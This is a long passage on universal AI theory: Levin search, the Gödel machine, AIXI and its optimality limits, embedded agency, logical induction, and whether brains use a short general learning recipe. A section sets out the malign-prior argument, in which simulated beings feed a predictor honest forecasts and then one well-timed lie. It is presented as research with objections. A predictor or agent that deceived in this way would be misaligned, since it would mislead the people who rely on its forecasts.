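Levin search also learns nothing from one problem to the next. If it spends a year finding a program that solves one puzzle, it begins the next with the same list and the same shares of time. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a version, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, that stores successful programs so that new ones can use them. Suppose a solution takes 60 bits to write from scratch, but 50 of those bits repeat a stored program that a 10-bit instruction can call. The new program is then 20 bits long, and the slowdown falls from 2⁶⁰ to 2²⁰, or from about 10¹⁸ to a million. In Schmidhuber's experiments, the system first solved simpler tasks and then learned a general method for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs that takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs.

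The saving depends on having suitable problems in a suitable order. The problems must also have something in common, because a stored program doesn't help with an unrelated problem.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, goes further by letting a program rewrite any part of itself. The program starts with axioms that describe its own code, the computer it runs on, what is known about its surroundings, and a measure of success. Part of the program searches for proofs, as in Hutter's algorithm. It looks for a proof that replacing some of its code with a particular new piece would lead to more expected success than leaving the code alone and continuing to search, and it makes the change if it finds one. The new code can replace the proof search itself, so a lucky early discovery could speed up later ones, whereas Hutter's algorithm goes through proofs in the same order forever.

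Schmidhuber argued that each such change is the best available, because the proof shows that making it is better than waiting for something better. That holds only relative to the axioms, and the machine has to pass over any improvement that it can't prove to be one. It also can't make its first change until the original proof search succeeds. If the shortest useful proof is 1,000 characters long and the search goes through proofs blindly, the wait is about as long as for Hutter's algorithm. A designer can shorten it by starting with a better search, but must then supply the knowledge of where to look.

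## Does the recipe still dominate when the reasoner must act in the world it is part of?

There is a short ideal rule for choosing actions, but it has no guarantee like the regret bound for Solomonoff prediction. A weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever the forecast was, while someone who acts sees only the results of the actions they chose. Some actions also make it impossible to try the others later.

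The rule is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000 by combining Solomonoff's weighting of programs with planning for reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), an agent chooses an action at each step, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which we can take to be a number between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can by a final step, m.

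### AIXI's formula

Write a(k) for the action at step k, r(k) for the reward, and x(k) for the observation and reward together. AIXI's choice of a(k) is

    argmax_a(k) Σ_x(k) max_a(k+1) Σ_x(k+1) … max_a(m) Σ_x(m) [r(k) + … + r(m)] × Σ_q 2^(−length of q)

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- Each program q is a possible environment, which reads actions and prints observations and rewards. The last sum covers the programs that print everything the agent has seen so far, followed by one imagined future. Shorter programs get more weight.
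- The square brackets hold the total reward in that imagined future.
- Each Σ over x averages over what the environment might do next, and each max picks the agent's best response to it.
- The argmax picks the action that starts the best plan. After the environment replies, AIXI calculates everything again.

This resembles the ideal rule for chess, except that AIXI averages over the environment's replies where the chess rule assumes the worst one.

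Suppose a machine has two buttons, and only two programs fit what the agent has seen. In both programs, button A always gives a reward of 0.6. In the 10-bit program, "Dud", button B gives nothing. In the 12-bit program, "Jackpot", it gives a reward of 1. Dud is two bits shorter, so it gets four times the weight, and the agent assigns Dud a probability of 0.8 and Jackpot 0.2. If the agent presses B once, it will know which program is right.

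| Presses left | Expected reward from pressing A every time | Expected reward from trying B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.32 |

With ten presses left, AIXI tries B. It has a 0.2 chance of earning 10 in total, and a 0.8 chance of earning nothing on the first press and 0.6 on each of the other nine. AIXI explores when its prior leads it to expect that the information will add more reward later than it gives up now, and the formula contains no separate instruction to explore.

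### AIXItl and the rivals it matches

No program can carry out AIXI's calculation, for the same reason that none can carry out Solomonoff's. Hutter therefore designed AIXItl, which a very large computer could run. It considers only programs of up to l bits that take up to t steps per action.

An averaging program for prediction can score all its rivals on the same data. An agent can't do this, because it never sees what would have happened if it had followed another program's advice. So each program in AIXItl has to supply an estimate of the reward it will earn as well as an action. AIXItl then works as follows:

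1. Go through all proofs up to a certain length. Keep each program within the limits for which there is a proof that its estimates never exceed its true expected reward, as calculated with AIXI's weights.
2. At each step, run all these programs for t steps. If one doesn't finish, count its estimate as zero.
3. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimate is, in every situation, at least as high as that of any rival within the same limits on program length, computation time and proof length. The theorem compares estimates, so it doesn't cover a rival that acts very well but can't prove that its actions are good. Hutter doubted that a very capable program could choose well without some process of justification, but he accepted that it might not be able to turn that justification into a suitable number. AIXItl can also run into trouble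 when it switches between programs, just as few chess players can take over a stranger's game halfway through and carry on the same plan.

AIXItl's own code is short because its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits. But each action takes about 2ˡ × t steps. If proofs may be 1,000 bits long, checking them all takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps before the agent first acts. AIXI is simple and seemed to Hutter to serve every need, so he rejected the common view that intelligence is too complicated for a few formulas. But he agreed that designers of practical systems should supply special-purpose methods from the start.

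### Why the regret bound doesn't carry over

AIXI's predictions about the results of the actions it takes converge to the truth, but its predictions about actions it never takes might not. It may need those predictions to choose well.

Hutter gave an example with two environments. In one, taking action 0 first earns a reward of 1 at every later step, and taking action 1 first earns nothing ever. In the other, the results are reversed. Whichever action an agent takes first, it will earn nothing in one of the two environments, while a rival that happened to choose the other action earns the maximum forever. The rival's lead grows without limit, although both environments have very short programs.

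Even when an agent can recover from its mistakes, it may have to make a great many of them before it succeeds. Suppose a door opens to one fixed code of 20 random bits. A predictor that sees the code typed repeatedly loses only about 20 bits in total. An agent that has to find the code, and learns only whether each attempt worked, may need 1,048,575 failed attempts. In general, if the environment's description length is K bits, a predictor loses about K bits, while an agent may fail about 2ᴷ times.

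Hutter didn't count these problems against AIXI, because no other agent without prior knowledge could do better on them. He expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no program could learn significantly faster, and he looked for weaker properties that would support this. One property he proved was Pareto optimality. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and it is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

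### Every policy passes the test

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival to the policy of always pressing A does better in some environment, it must press a different button there at some point. We can write a program for another environment that produces the same history up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent presses A and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse in that environment. The same argument works for any policy, including one that does nothing, so Pareto optimality gives no reason to prefer AIXI.

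Leike and Hutter also showed that a bad prior, which they call a dogmatic prior, can stop AIXI from exploring. For any policy that a program can carry out, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but permanently stops giving reward after a single departure. Suppose the prior gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight and the ordinary mixture of all programs 1 per cent. AIXI can then expect an average reward of at most 0.01 per step from departing, so it will follow the policy for as long as it expects more than that from doing so. The weights never change while it follows the policy, because the environment and the mixture make identical predictions until it departs.

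If the policy is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the rest wrong, AIXI earns a third of the possible reward, while an agent that guesses by tossing a coin earns half.

The same prior would raise a predictor's total loss by at most about 7 bits, because the altered machine can run any ordinary program after an instruction of about that length. We needed a machine with a million-bit password to do serious harm to prediction. But for an agent, a small change of universal machine can have permanent consequences, and Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem.

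This also undermined a well-known measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter had defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same universal machine as the test. But for some choices of machine, AIXI scores close to the minimum, and for others, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

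AIXI can stop exploring even with a reasonable prior. This matters because a defender can dismiss a dogmatic prior as contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind it are unnatural. In the example with two buttons, suppose the presses never end but the agent values each reward at 80 per cent of the same reward one step earlier. On a scale where earning 1 forever is worth 1, always pressing A is worth 0.6 and trying B first is worth 0.584. AIXI therefore presses A forever and learns nothing about B. If Jackpot is true, it forgoes 0.4 at every step.

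In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) report Laurent Orseau's proof that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior learns to act well, even on average in the long run, in every computable environment. The proof refuted one of Hutter's conjectures about AIXI.

### Acting well in the long run

Lattimore and Hutter define two standards for an agent that discounts later rewards. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its position. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap, averaged over time, approaches zero, which allows it to keep making mistakes as long as they become rare.

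They proved three negative results for computable environments without randomness:

- No agent meets the strong standard, if a program can calculate its discounting. Suppose "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. An agent that meets the standard must eventually stop making long runs of "down". It will then never discover whether, after that date, a long run of "down" would have unlocked a reward of 1.
- No computable agent meets even the weak standard, because an environment can run the agent's program and pay only for the opposite action.
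- If the distance an agent looks ahead grows in proportion to its age, it may be unable to meet the weak standard even with infinite hardware. Exploring far enough ahead would take up too much of its life.

They also constructed an incomputable agent that meets the weak standard when each reward counts for a fixed fraction of the one before.

Later work found more ways around these limits. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) studied an agent that picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current weights. The agent acts as if that hypothesis were true for long enough to cover most of the reward it cares about, and then picks again. In the two-button example, it picks Jackpot one time in five, presses B and learns whether Jackpot is true. They proved that the expected gap between this agent and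 the best policy goes to zero in every environment on its list, whatever positive weights it starts with, so a dogmatic prior can delay its learning but can't prevent it.

This method, called Thompson sampling, can explore too much. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,001 levers. One is known to give a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. An agent that plans like AIXI takes the 0.99 if it isn't very patient. Thompson sampling tries about 500 worthless levers on average to gain an extra 0.01 per pull.

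Leike and colleagues pointed out that the 2011 proof against meeting the strong standard applied only to agents that don't randomise. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, then found a randomising agent that meets the standard, provided it looks only a limited distance ahead. The agent is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and because there is a finite amount to learn, it explores less and less. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds an agent that becomes nearly optimal in the long run without using a model of its environment.

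There are short ideal rules for action that learn in every computable environment, although AIXI isn't one of them. None of the guarantees limits how long the learning takes, and Leike and colleagues think a guarantee covering a finite time is probably impossible without further assumptions.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

Both standards compare an agent with the best policy from its current position. If the agent falls into a pit where no action earns any reward, all policies are equally good there, so the agent counts as optimal from then on. Lattimore and Hutter thought this problem was unavoidable for learning in general environments.

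We could instead measure the agent's regret, which is the reward it misses by not following a policy chosen with full knowledge of the environment. Leike and colleagues showed that the average regret per step of Thompson sampling falls to zero if the agent can always recover from its mistakes and its discounting meets some mild conditions. If some mistakes are permanent, no agent is guaranteed to achieve this.

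Exploring agents may be especially likely to come to harm. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) considered environments where rewards don't stay nearly perfect forever. An agent in such an environment can't rule out that something it hasn't tried would be better, so to meet the strong standard it must keep trying everything. They proved that every event one could name then either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or ends up unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since anything that can act freely in the real world could find a way to destroy itself.

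Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor do its exploring. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never has to ask for help. This guarantee is more modest and depends on a mentor who already knows how to stay out of danger. Hutter made a similar concession about robots in 2003. A robot may work perfectly until its battery runs out, and by then it is too late to learn about charging. He concluded that such a robot needs some built-in abilities, just as animals have reflexes and protected childhoods.

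Unlike a predictor, an agent can lose everything because it lacks a single bit of knowledge. Defenders of a short recipe therefore need a weaker claim about action, for instance that when mistakes are reversible, no agent with the same starting knowledge does much better than one that follows the recipe.

### When the agent is part of the world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI acting in its environment to a person playing a video game, who knows that nothing in the game can rewrite their mind. A real agent runs on a physical computer, which other things in the world can damage or alter. AIXI could learn that dropping an anvil on a certain box has always been followed by low rewards, but its formula cannot express that the box is doing the calculation.

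The most direct repair is to let one set of programs generate both the actions and the observations, so that the agent also predicts its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter tested this with a very simple environment that repeats each of the agent's actions back to it. They proved that Levin's form of Solomonoff's rule can fail to learn this environment if someone chooses the actions to confuse it. Solomonoff's rescaled version learns every environment of this kind that involves no chance. Nobody knows whether an agent using Levin's form would ever choose the confusing actions itself.

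Other agents create a related difficulty. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a program can estimate from below. But AIXI itself is harder to compute than that, so an environment that contains a second AIXI isn't among the first one's hypotheses, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains. Each agent therefore gives no weight to the truth about the other, which game theorists call the grain of truth problem.

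The diagonal argument seems to show that agents can't reliably predict each other, since an agent that can predict its opponent can also do the opposite of what its opponent predicts. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) avoided this problem with a reflective oracle. The oracle reports whether a given program, which may consult the same oracle, will output 1 with a probability above some threshold. If the probability exactly equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

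Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. Either fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 after a yes and always output 1 after a no. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

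With this oracle, agents can consider environments that contain equally powerful agents. A rival that tries to do the opposite of every prediction gains nothing, because its output becomes a coin toss that nobody with the same oracle could predict. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proved that if all the players use Thompson sampling, they approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing only its own policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extended the solution to any game that a program can describe, even if the players don't know which game they are in.

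An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if they cooperate, but each is tempted to betray the other, and endless betrayal is also an equilibrium. The theory in Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), does not guarantee that the players will cooperate.

Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective oracles. One such oracle is limit-computable, which gives the reflective version of AIXI a method that improves the longer it runs. No one has shown this for the original AIXI. The serious limitation of this approach is that it still describes agents with unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what it implies about an agent deciding whether to make itself faster.

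A variant called Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It learns to predict its own behaviour, and at each step takes the action that looks best assuming it will then behave as predicted. The 2025 paper on grains of truth used a reflective oracle to build such an agent with consistent beliefs about itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies self-prediction to groups of similar agents, where each agent can learn about the others by learning about itself.

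### Being unsure about mathematics

AIXI and Solomonoff's rule never have to guess the result of a calculation, because they can complete every calculation instantly. A reasoner inside the world must often act before it can finish a calculation. It may need to judge how likely it is that the trillionth digit of pi is a 7, or that a program contains no errors. The laws of probability don't help, because they assign probability 1 to every provable statement, even one that nobody has proved yet.

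In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI treated such probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. Each day a proof-searching program announces more theorems, and the market sets a price for every statement it considers. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

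For example, suppose the market keeps charging 20 cents for a share in "the nth digit of pi is a 7" as n grows. About a tenth of the digits appear to be 7s. A trader that kept selling these shares would make about 10 cents on each, without limit, so the price must fall towards 10 cents unless someone finds a pattern in the digits. The market can also come to set high prices on a series of theorems long before it has proofs of them, because a trader that noticed the series could otherwise keep buying shares in them cheaply.

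Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that sets such prices. Each day it simulates a growing list of traders with limited budgets and searches for prices at which their combined orders can't make a significant profit, whatever turns out to be true. Each trader's orders must change gradually as prices change, which ensures that suitable prices exist. This also lets the algorithm price statements that refer to the market. If a statement is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, the price settles near 50 cents, much as the reflective oracle gives a random answer.

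The algorithm always finishes, but it is far too slow to use, and its guarantees set no limit on how long the prices take to become good. Like the averaging program for prediction, it has much more computing time than its rivals. It also sets only probabilities, so we would still need a theory of action for how to use them.

### Reasoners inside the hypotheses

Solomonoff's list of programs includes simulations of entire universes, some of which may contain intelligent beings. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that these beings might take control of the predictions. Mark Xu set out the argument in full in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

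The argument starts with beings who live in a universe with simple laws and a great deal of computing power. They work out that reasoners elsewhere use Solomonoff's rule to make important decisions, and they simulate those reasoners to learn what data the reasoners will have seen. Then they write the same data at a conspicuous place in their own universe and continue it with false predictions that serve their own ends. The program "run this universe and read the output at that place" is then a hypothesis that fits all the data so far.

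This program could be shorter than the honest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laws of our universe take 500 bits to specify and picking out the camera that supplies our data takes another 300, so the honest hypothesis is 800 bits long. The other universe's laws might also take 500 bits, but its inhabitants can choose a place that takes only 50 bits to specify. If there are few decisions worth influencing, choosing one of them might take another 100. Their hypothesis is then 650 bits long, so it starts with 2¹⁵⁰ times the weight of the honest one.

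The regret bound still holds. Solomonoff's rule can lose at most about 800 bits more than the honest hypothesis, so the false predictions can't continue for long. But the beings could predict honestly for years and lie once, when the decision matters most. An agent that can fall into traps may never recover from that one mistake.

One reply is that many groups of beings would want different outcomes, including some who want the true prediction to prevail, and it is unclear how their efforts would balance. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suspects that the argument would fail if made precise, and adds that any robot we build would use an approximation of Solomonoff's rule, to which the argument might not apply.

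By the time he wrote that post in April 2025, Wyeth had come to take the argument more seriously, though with many reservations, because Solomonoff's rule doesn't account for the possibility that it is running on a computer. Anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, and a rule that ignores this may be open to manipulation. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the details of Solomonoff's rule matter little. If he is right, replacing the rule with another general prior would not remove the problem.

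The strength of the argument also depends on how much computing power is available. Simulating a universe long enough for intelligent life to appear takes an enormous number of steps, so such beings can't influence a predictor that runs each hypothesis for only a million steps. The averaging program could simulate them if its limits on length and time were generous, and so could AIXItl.

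## Do brains run on a short general recipe?

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, so whatever procedure it follows is an efficient program. If that program is short, a short program can reason well on real hardware. A long program wouldn't rule out a shorter one, because evolution keeps what works without simplifying it. Brains are weaker evidence about the ideal rule. Solomonoff's regret bound would hold even if every human thought came from a separate trick, and a brain that used one elegant method might still reason much worse than some other program.

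### How much can the genome specify?

An adult brain contains about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and their strengths store much of what the person has learned. The human genome, which guides the development of the entire body, including the brain, has only about 3 billion base pairs. Each base pair can take four forms and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

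Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, illustrate the mismatch by comparing humans with a tiny worm. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table showing which ones connect takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome holds about 200 million bits, easily enough for the table. The human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 10 billion neurons, and listing its connections might take 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome holds less than a hundred-thousandth of that, so it must contain rules for growing connections, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which specifies a grid of any size.

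Only part of the human genome seems to matter. Researchers at Oxford estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves about 8 per cent of it, or about 500 million bits. That is equivalent to about 1.5 million lines of ordinary code at 40 characters a line, and some of it is for building organs other than the brain, such as the heart and the liver.

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen tried to estimate how much genetic information makes people cleverer than chimpanzees. He assumes the two genomes differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits, and supposes that half of these bits concern the brain. English text carries about 1 bit per letter, so 125 million bits correspond to about 25 million words, or 30 King James Bibles. Even a coarse description of every connection in an adult brain would take about half a billion times as much information.

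These figures are rough. Complete ape genomes from 2025 show larger differences, because at least an eighth of one ape's genome has no simple one-to-one match in another's. But much of the unmatched DNA consists of repeats, which can be described briefly. Nielsen also acknowledges that most of his 125 million bits may be fine-tuning, or that chimpanzees may already have the important principles.

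The genome argument puts an upper limit on the length of the brain's program. It shows that the program can be much shorter than a description of an adult brain, since learning must supply nearly all of that description. But the limit still leaves room for many specialised mechanisms. If each takes 1,000 lines of code, 500 million bits can hold about 1,500 of them, which is plenty for the diverse mind that Minsky described. Nielsen himself doubts that anyone will ever find an intelligent program of up to 1,000 lines, though he thinks it is worth acting as if someone could.

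A small genome can also hold particular skills, as Shuvaev and colleagues showed with artificial neural networks. They trained a network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, with only about 2,000 adjustable numbers, represented the genome. It calculated the strength of each connection in the large network from the binary labels of the two neurons being connected. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small network to the result, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle. Eventually the rebuilt network recognised 94 per cent of digits before any further training, compared with 10 per cent for a network with random connections and about 98 per cent for a fully trained one.

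The researchers hoped that such strong compression would also pick out features useful for other tasks. But the network rebuilt for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a random one. In a harder experiment with colour photographs, compressed versions of the first two layers helped a network learn to read house numbers, while those of the last two layers slowed it down. The genome's small size therefore doesn't show that it encodes a general learner, because compressed instructions for particular skills would also fit in it.

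### What do the cell and the world supply?

A genome can't build a brain by itself. An egg cell reads it, chemistry folds the proteins it describes, and the embryo's neurons respond to one another and to signals from outside. The vision model that fits in 280 characters of PyTorch raises a similar problem, because those characters rely on a large library. If the cell plays the same role as that library, 500 million bits could understate the length of the brain's program.

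The cell probably adds little that is specific to reasoning, though, because oak cells use much the same machinery to read their genes.

The child's surroundings matter more. A child who grows up without other people doesn't learn mathematics, and may never learn to speak properly. What other people teach counts as learned knowledge, like the table that the letter-counting program filled from novels. But if the brain works only when adults give it carefully arranged lessons, then part of the program is in the lessons.

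In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, gives the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without a grammatical language to copy. This is good evidence that children can invent grammar as well as imitate it. However, the children had one another, and later groups of pupils made the language richer.

### Is the cortex one learning machine?

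Most of the human cortex has about six layers of neurons, and the layers look similar in the areas that handle sight, sound, movement and language. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle suggested that all these areas perform the same basic operation on different inputs. If he was right, the genome could encode one small circuit that is repeated millions of times.

Byrnes defends a version of this idea in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026). He thinks that anyone who fully understood one area of the cortex would be well on the way to understanding all the others, and that the differences between areas resemble different settings of a single program, such as learning speed. He points out that the cortex changes gradually from older parts with three layers to parts with six. Two unrelated programs, such as one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles,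 have no gradual series of useful programs between them.

Experiments on ferrets provide more direct evidence. In a study published in 2000, Mriganka Sur's team operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. In a normal visual cortex, each small group of neurons responds best to edges at a particular angle, and neighbouring groups prefer similar angles. A map of this kind also developed in the rewired auditory cortex, though it was less orderly.

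Sur and two colleagues then tested whether rewired ferrets could use the signals this cortex received. They trained ferrets to go to one place for a reward after a light and to another after a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets mostly went to the place they had learned to go after a light. They could also tell wide stripes from narrow ones, but not as finely as normal ferrets. Nielsen warns that these are crude tests of vision. The tests also involve two sensory areas, so they don't show whether the areas people use for planning or mathematics learn in the same way.

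In people who have been blind since early childhood, reading Braille activates the visual cortex. Leonardo Cohen and colleagues found in 1997 that disrupting this area with magnetic pulses made such readers misidentify letters. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* adds that some artificial networks develop internal features resembling those in the corresponding parts of the cortex. This suggests that a learner can find those features in its data without instructions for each one.

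Some researchers doubt that the cortex is uniform. By one count it has 180 distinguishable areas, which lie in much the same places in everyone. Artificial networks, by contrast, usually divide up the work differently when they start from different random connections. Supporters of uniformity can reply that the nerves from the eyes and ears always arrive at the same places. In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) reported that after nearly four decades there was still no consensus that a single repeated circuit exists, and little evidence that such a circuit could account for everything the cortex does, even in simple mammals.

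An email conversation involving Adam Marblestone, released by Open Philanthropy, distinguishes a common learning rule from a common computation. People on both sides sometimes confuse the two. An artificial network usually has the same learning rule everywhere, but its parts may do very different things after training. The short-recipe view needs only a common learning rule, so a difference in how two areas of an adult brain process signals is weak evidence against it.

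### Bigger brains and other clever animals

If the cortex runs one general learning program, adding cortex should help even if the program stays the same. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, roughly what we would expect in a primate brain that size. An African elephant has about three times as many, but nearly all are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Its cortex has about a third as many neurons as ours.

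Within our own species, size matters much less. A 2015 analysis of 88 studies found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence-test scores, so volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. A larger brain could also have room for more specialised mechanisms, so these findings don't help much in deciding between the two views. Human brains may also differ from other brains in more than size. Nautilus' *We may owe our intelligence to our unique neurons* describes research in which human cortical neurons had more branches than those of other mammals, and a single neuron could carry out complex computations.

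Complex learning has also evolved more than once. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, and octopuses learn to open jars. The last common ancestor of crows and primates lived about 320 million years ago. The one we share with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. A crow's brain weighs about as much as two grapes and has no six-layered cortex. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms.

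Evolution has produced good learning repeatedly, which we wouldn't expect if it required one long and unlikely series of inventions. This is reasonable evidence that good designs are fairly easy to reach from many starting points, but it doesn't show that they are the same design. Birds, bats and insects all fly under the same laws of aerodynamics, but their wings work in different ways. Bird brains do show some sign of sharing a design with mammal brains. In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues found that nerve fibres in parts of the forebrains of pigeons and owls form repeated columns and layers, much as they do in the mammalian cortex. Nobody has found anything so similar in an octopus.

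### The case for special mechanisms

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued that the mind is like a Swiss Army knife, with separate tools for problems our ancestors often faced. They thought a general learner would often find out too late what works. For example, the children of close relatives are more likely to be ill, but anyone who had to learn this from the health of their own descendants would learn it too late. Natural selection can build in an aversion to incest because it has acted over thousands of generations. Hutter's robot has the same problem as the general learner, since it needs to know about charging before its battery runs out.

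Cosmides supported the theory with a logic puzzle devised by Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Usually fewer than a quarter give the right answer, A and 7. In another version, the cards describe four drinkers and show "beer", "cola", "25" and "16", and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. About three quarters of people correctly choose "beer" and "16", although the logic is the same.

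Familiarity alone doesn't explain the difference. Cosmides found that people also did well with unfamiliar rules, such as an invented tribe's rule that only men with a tattoo may eat cassava root. She concluded that people have a special mechanism for detecting cheats. But in 1995 Dan Sperber and two colleagues got similarly good results with rules that had nothing to do with cheating, by making the cases that would break the rule seem more relevant. A general ability to notice what is relevant might explain Cosmides's results too.

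Brain injuries seem to offer stronger evidence. In 2002 Valerie Stone, Cosmides, Tooby and others described a man with brain damage who solved 70 per cent of puzzles about safety precautions but only 39 per cent of those about cheating. Other people find the two kinds about equally hard. Some injuries leave people unable to recognise faces, or to speak fluently, while most of their other abilities remain.

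However, an ability isn't necessarily innate just because a brain injury can remove it. Damage to a small region on the left side of the brain can destroy the ability to read while leaving speech and even writing intact. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, and until recently most of them couldn't read, so a mechanism for reading can't have evolved. The region must have become specialised through learning. Byrnes adds that infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, and that people can live independently without a cerebellum.

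Many abilities are innate. Spiders build webs and whales swim soon after birth. *Complex computation from developmental priors* mentions hatchling turtles that head for the sea, mice that react to looming shapes, and humans who recognise face-like patterns in the womb. Byrnes accepts that animals have innate behaviours but thinks older parts of the brain produce them. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the mice run. On his account, more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume starts out useless and has to learn everything it does, while the brainstem and a few other parts work from birth.

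Studies of newborns can't easily settle this. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns who stick out their tongues are copying adults, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make them do it. By three months, an infant has already been awake for about 4 million seconds and could have learned a lot. Byrnes grants that learning from scratch doesn't imply a short program. The cortex could contain 50,000 different learning algorithms and still start out with no useful skills, so he also needs the evidence for uniformity.

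Steven Pinker, another defender of specialised mechanisms, argued in a debate on Scott Aaronson's blog that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and so there will be no "wonder algorithm". The conclusion doesn't follow, because one method can serve many goals. AIXI's formula, for instance, stays the same whatever the agent is rewarded for. Pinker's argument applies better to efficient programs, which may have to exploit features specific to one environment to be fast enough.

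### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and cites the human cortex as proof. The brain's program fits in a small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design later invented farming, science, computers and rockets. None of these had much to do with survival on the African savannah, so a set of tools for savannah problems seems a poor explanation of how people invented them.

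He also thinks that a program that learns from scratch has to be fairly simple, because it can rely only on very general facts, such as that patterns tend to recur and things consist of other things. He can imagine such a learner eventually inventing quantum mechanics, but not a hugely complicated program doing so, because quantum mechanics is so unlike anything our ancestors dealt with.

This is a good argument against the view that the mind has only narrow tools, but a weaker one against the view that it has a few dozen fairly general tools, because those could also have been useful far from the savannah. Quantum mechanics also depended on writing, instruments and centuries of earlier physics, so the individual brain only partly explains it.

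Byrnes believes that nobody has discovered the cortex's algorithm yet. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what each layer of the cortex does. He argues that if one of them were correct and complete, programmers could use it to simulate everything the cortex does, but existing simulations are only toy models. One objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes answers by comparing it to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that was still unproved when he wrote. He notes that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. That is true, but it doesn't show whether the missing algorithm is simple.

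The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the brain looks far more complex than a language model. He also doubted that a simple core would be quick to develop. He suggested that a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but reaching that point took many years of research.

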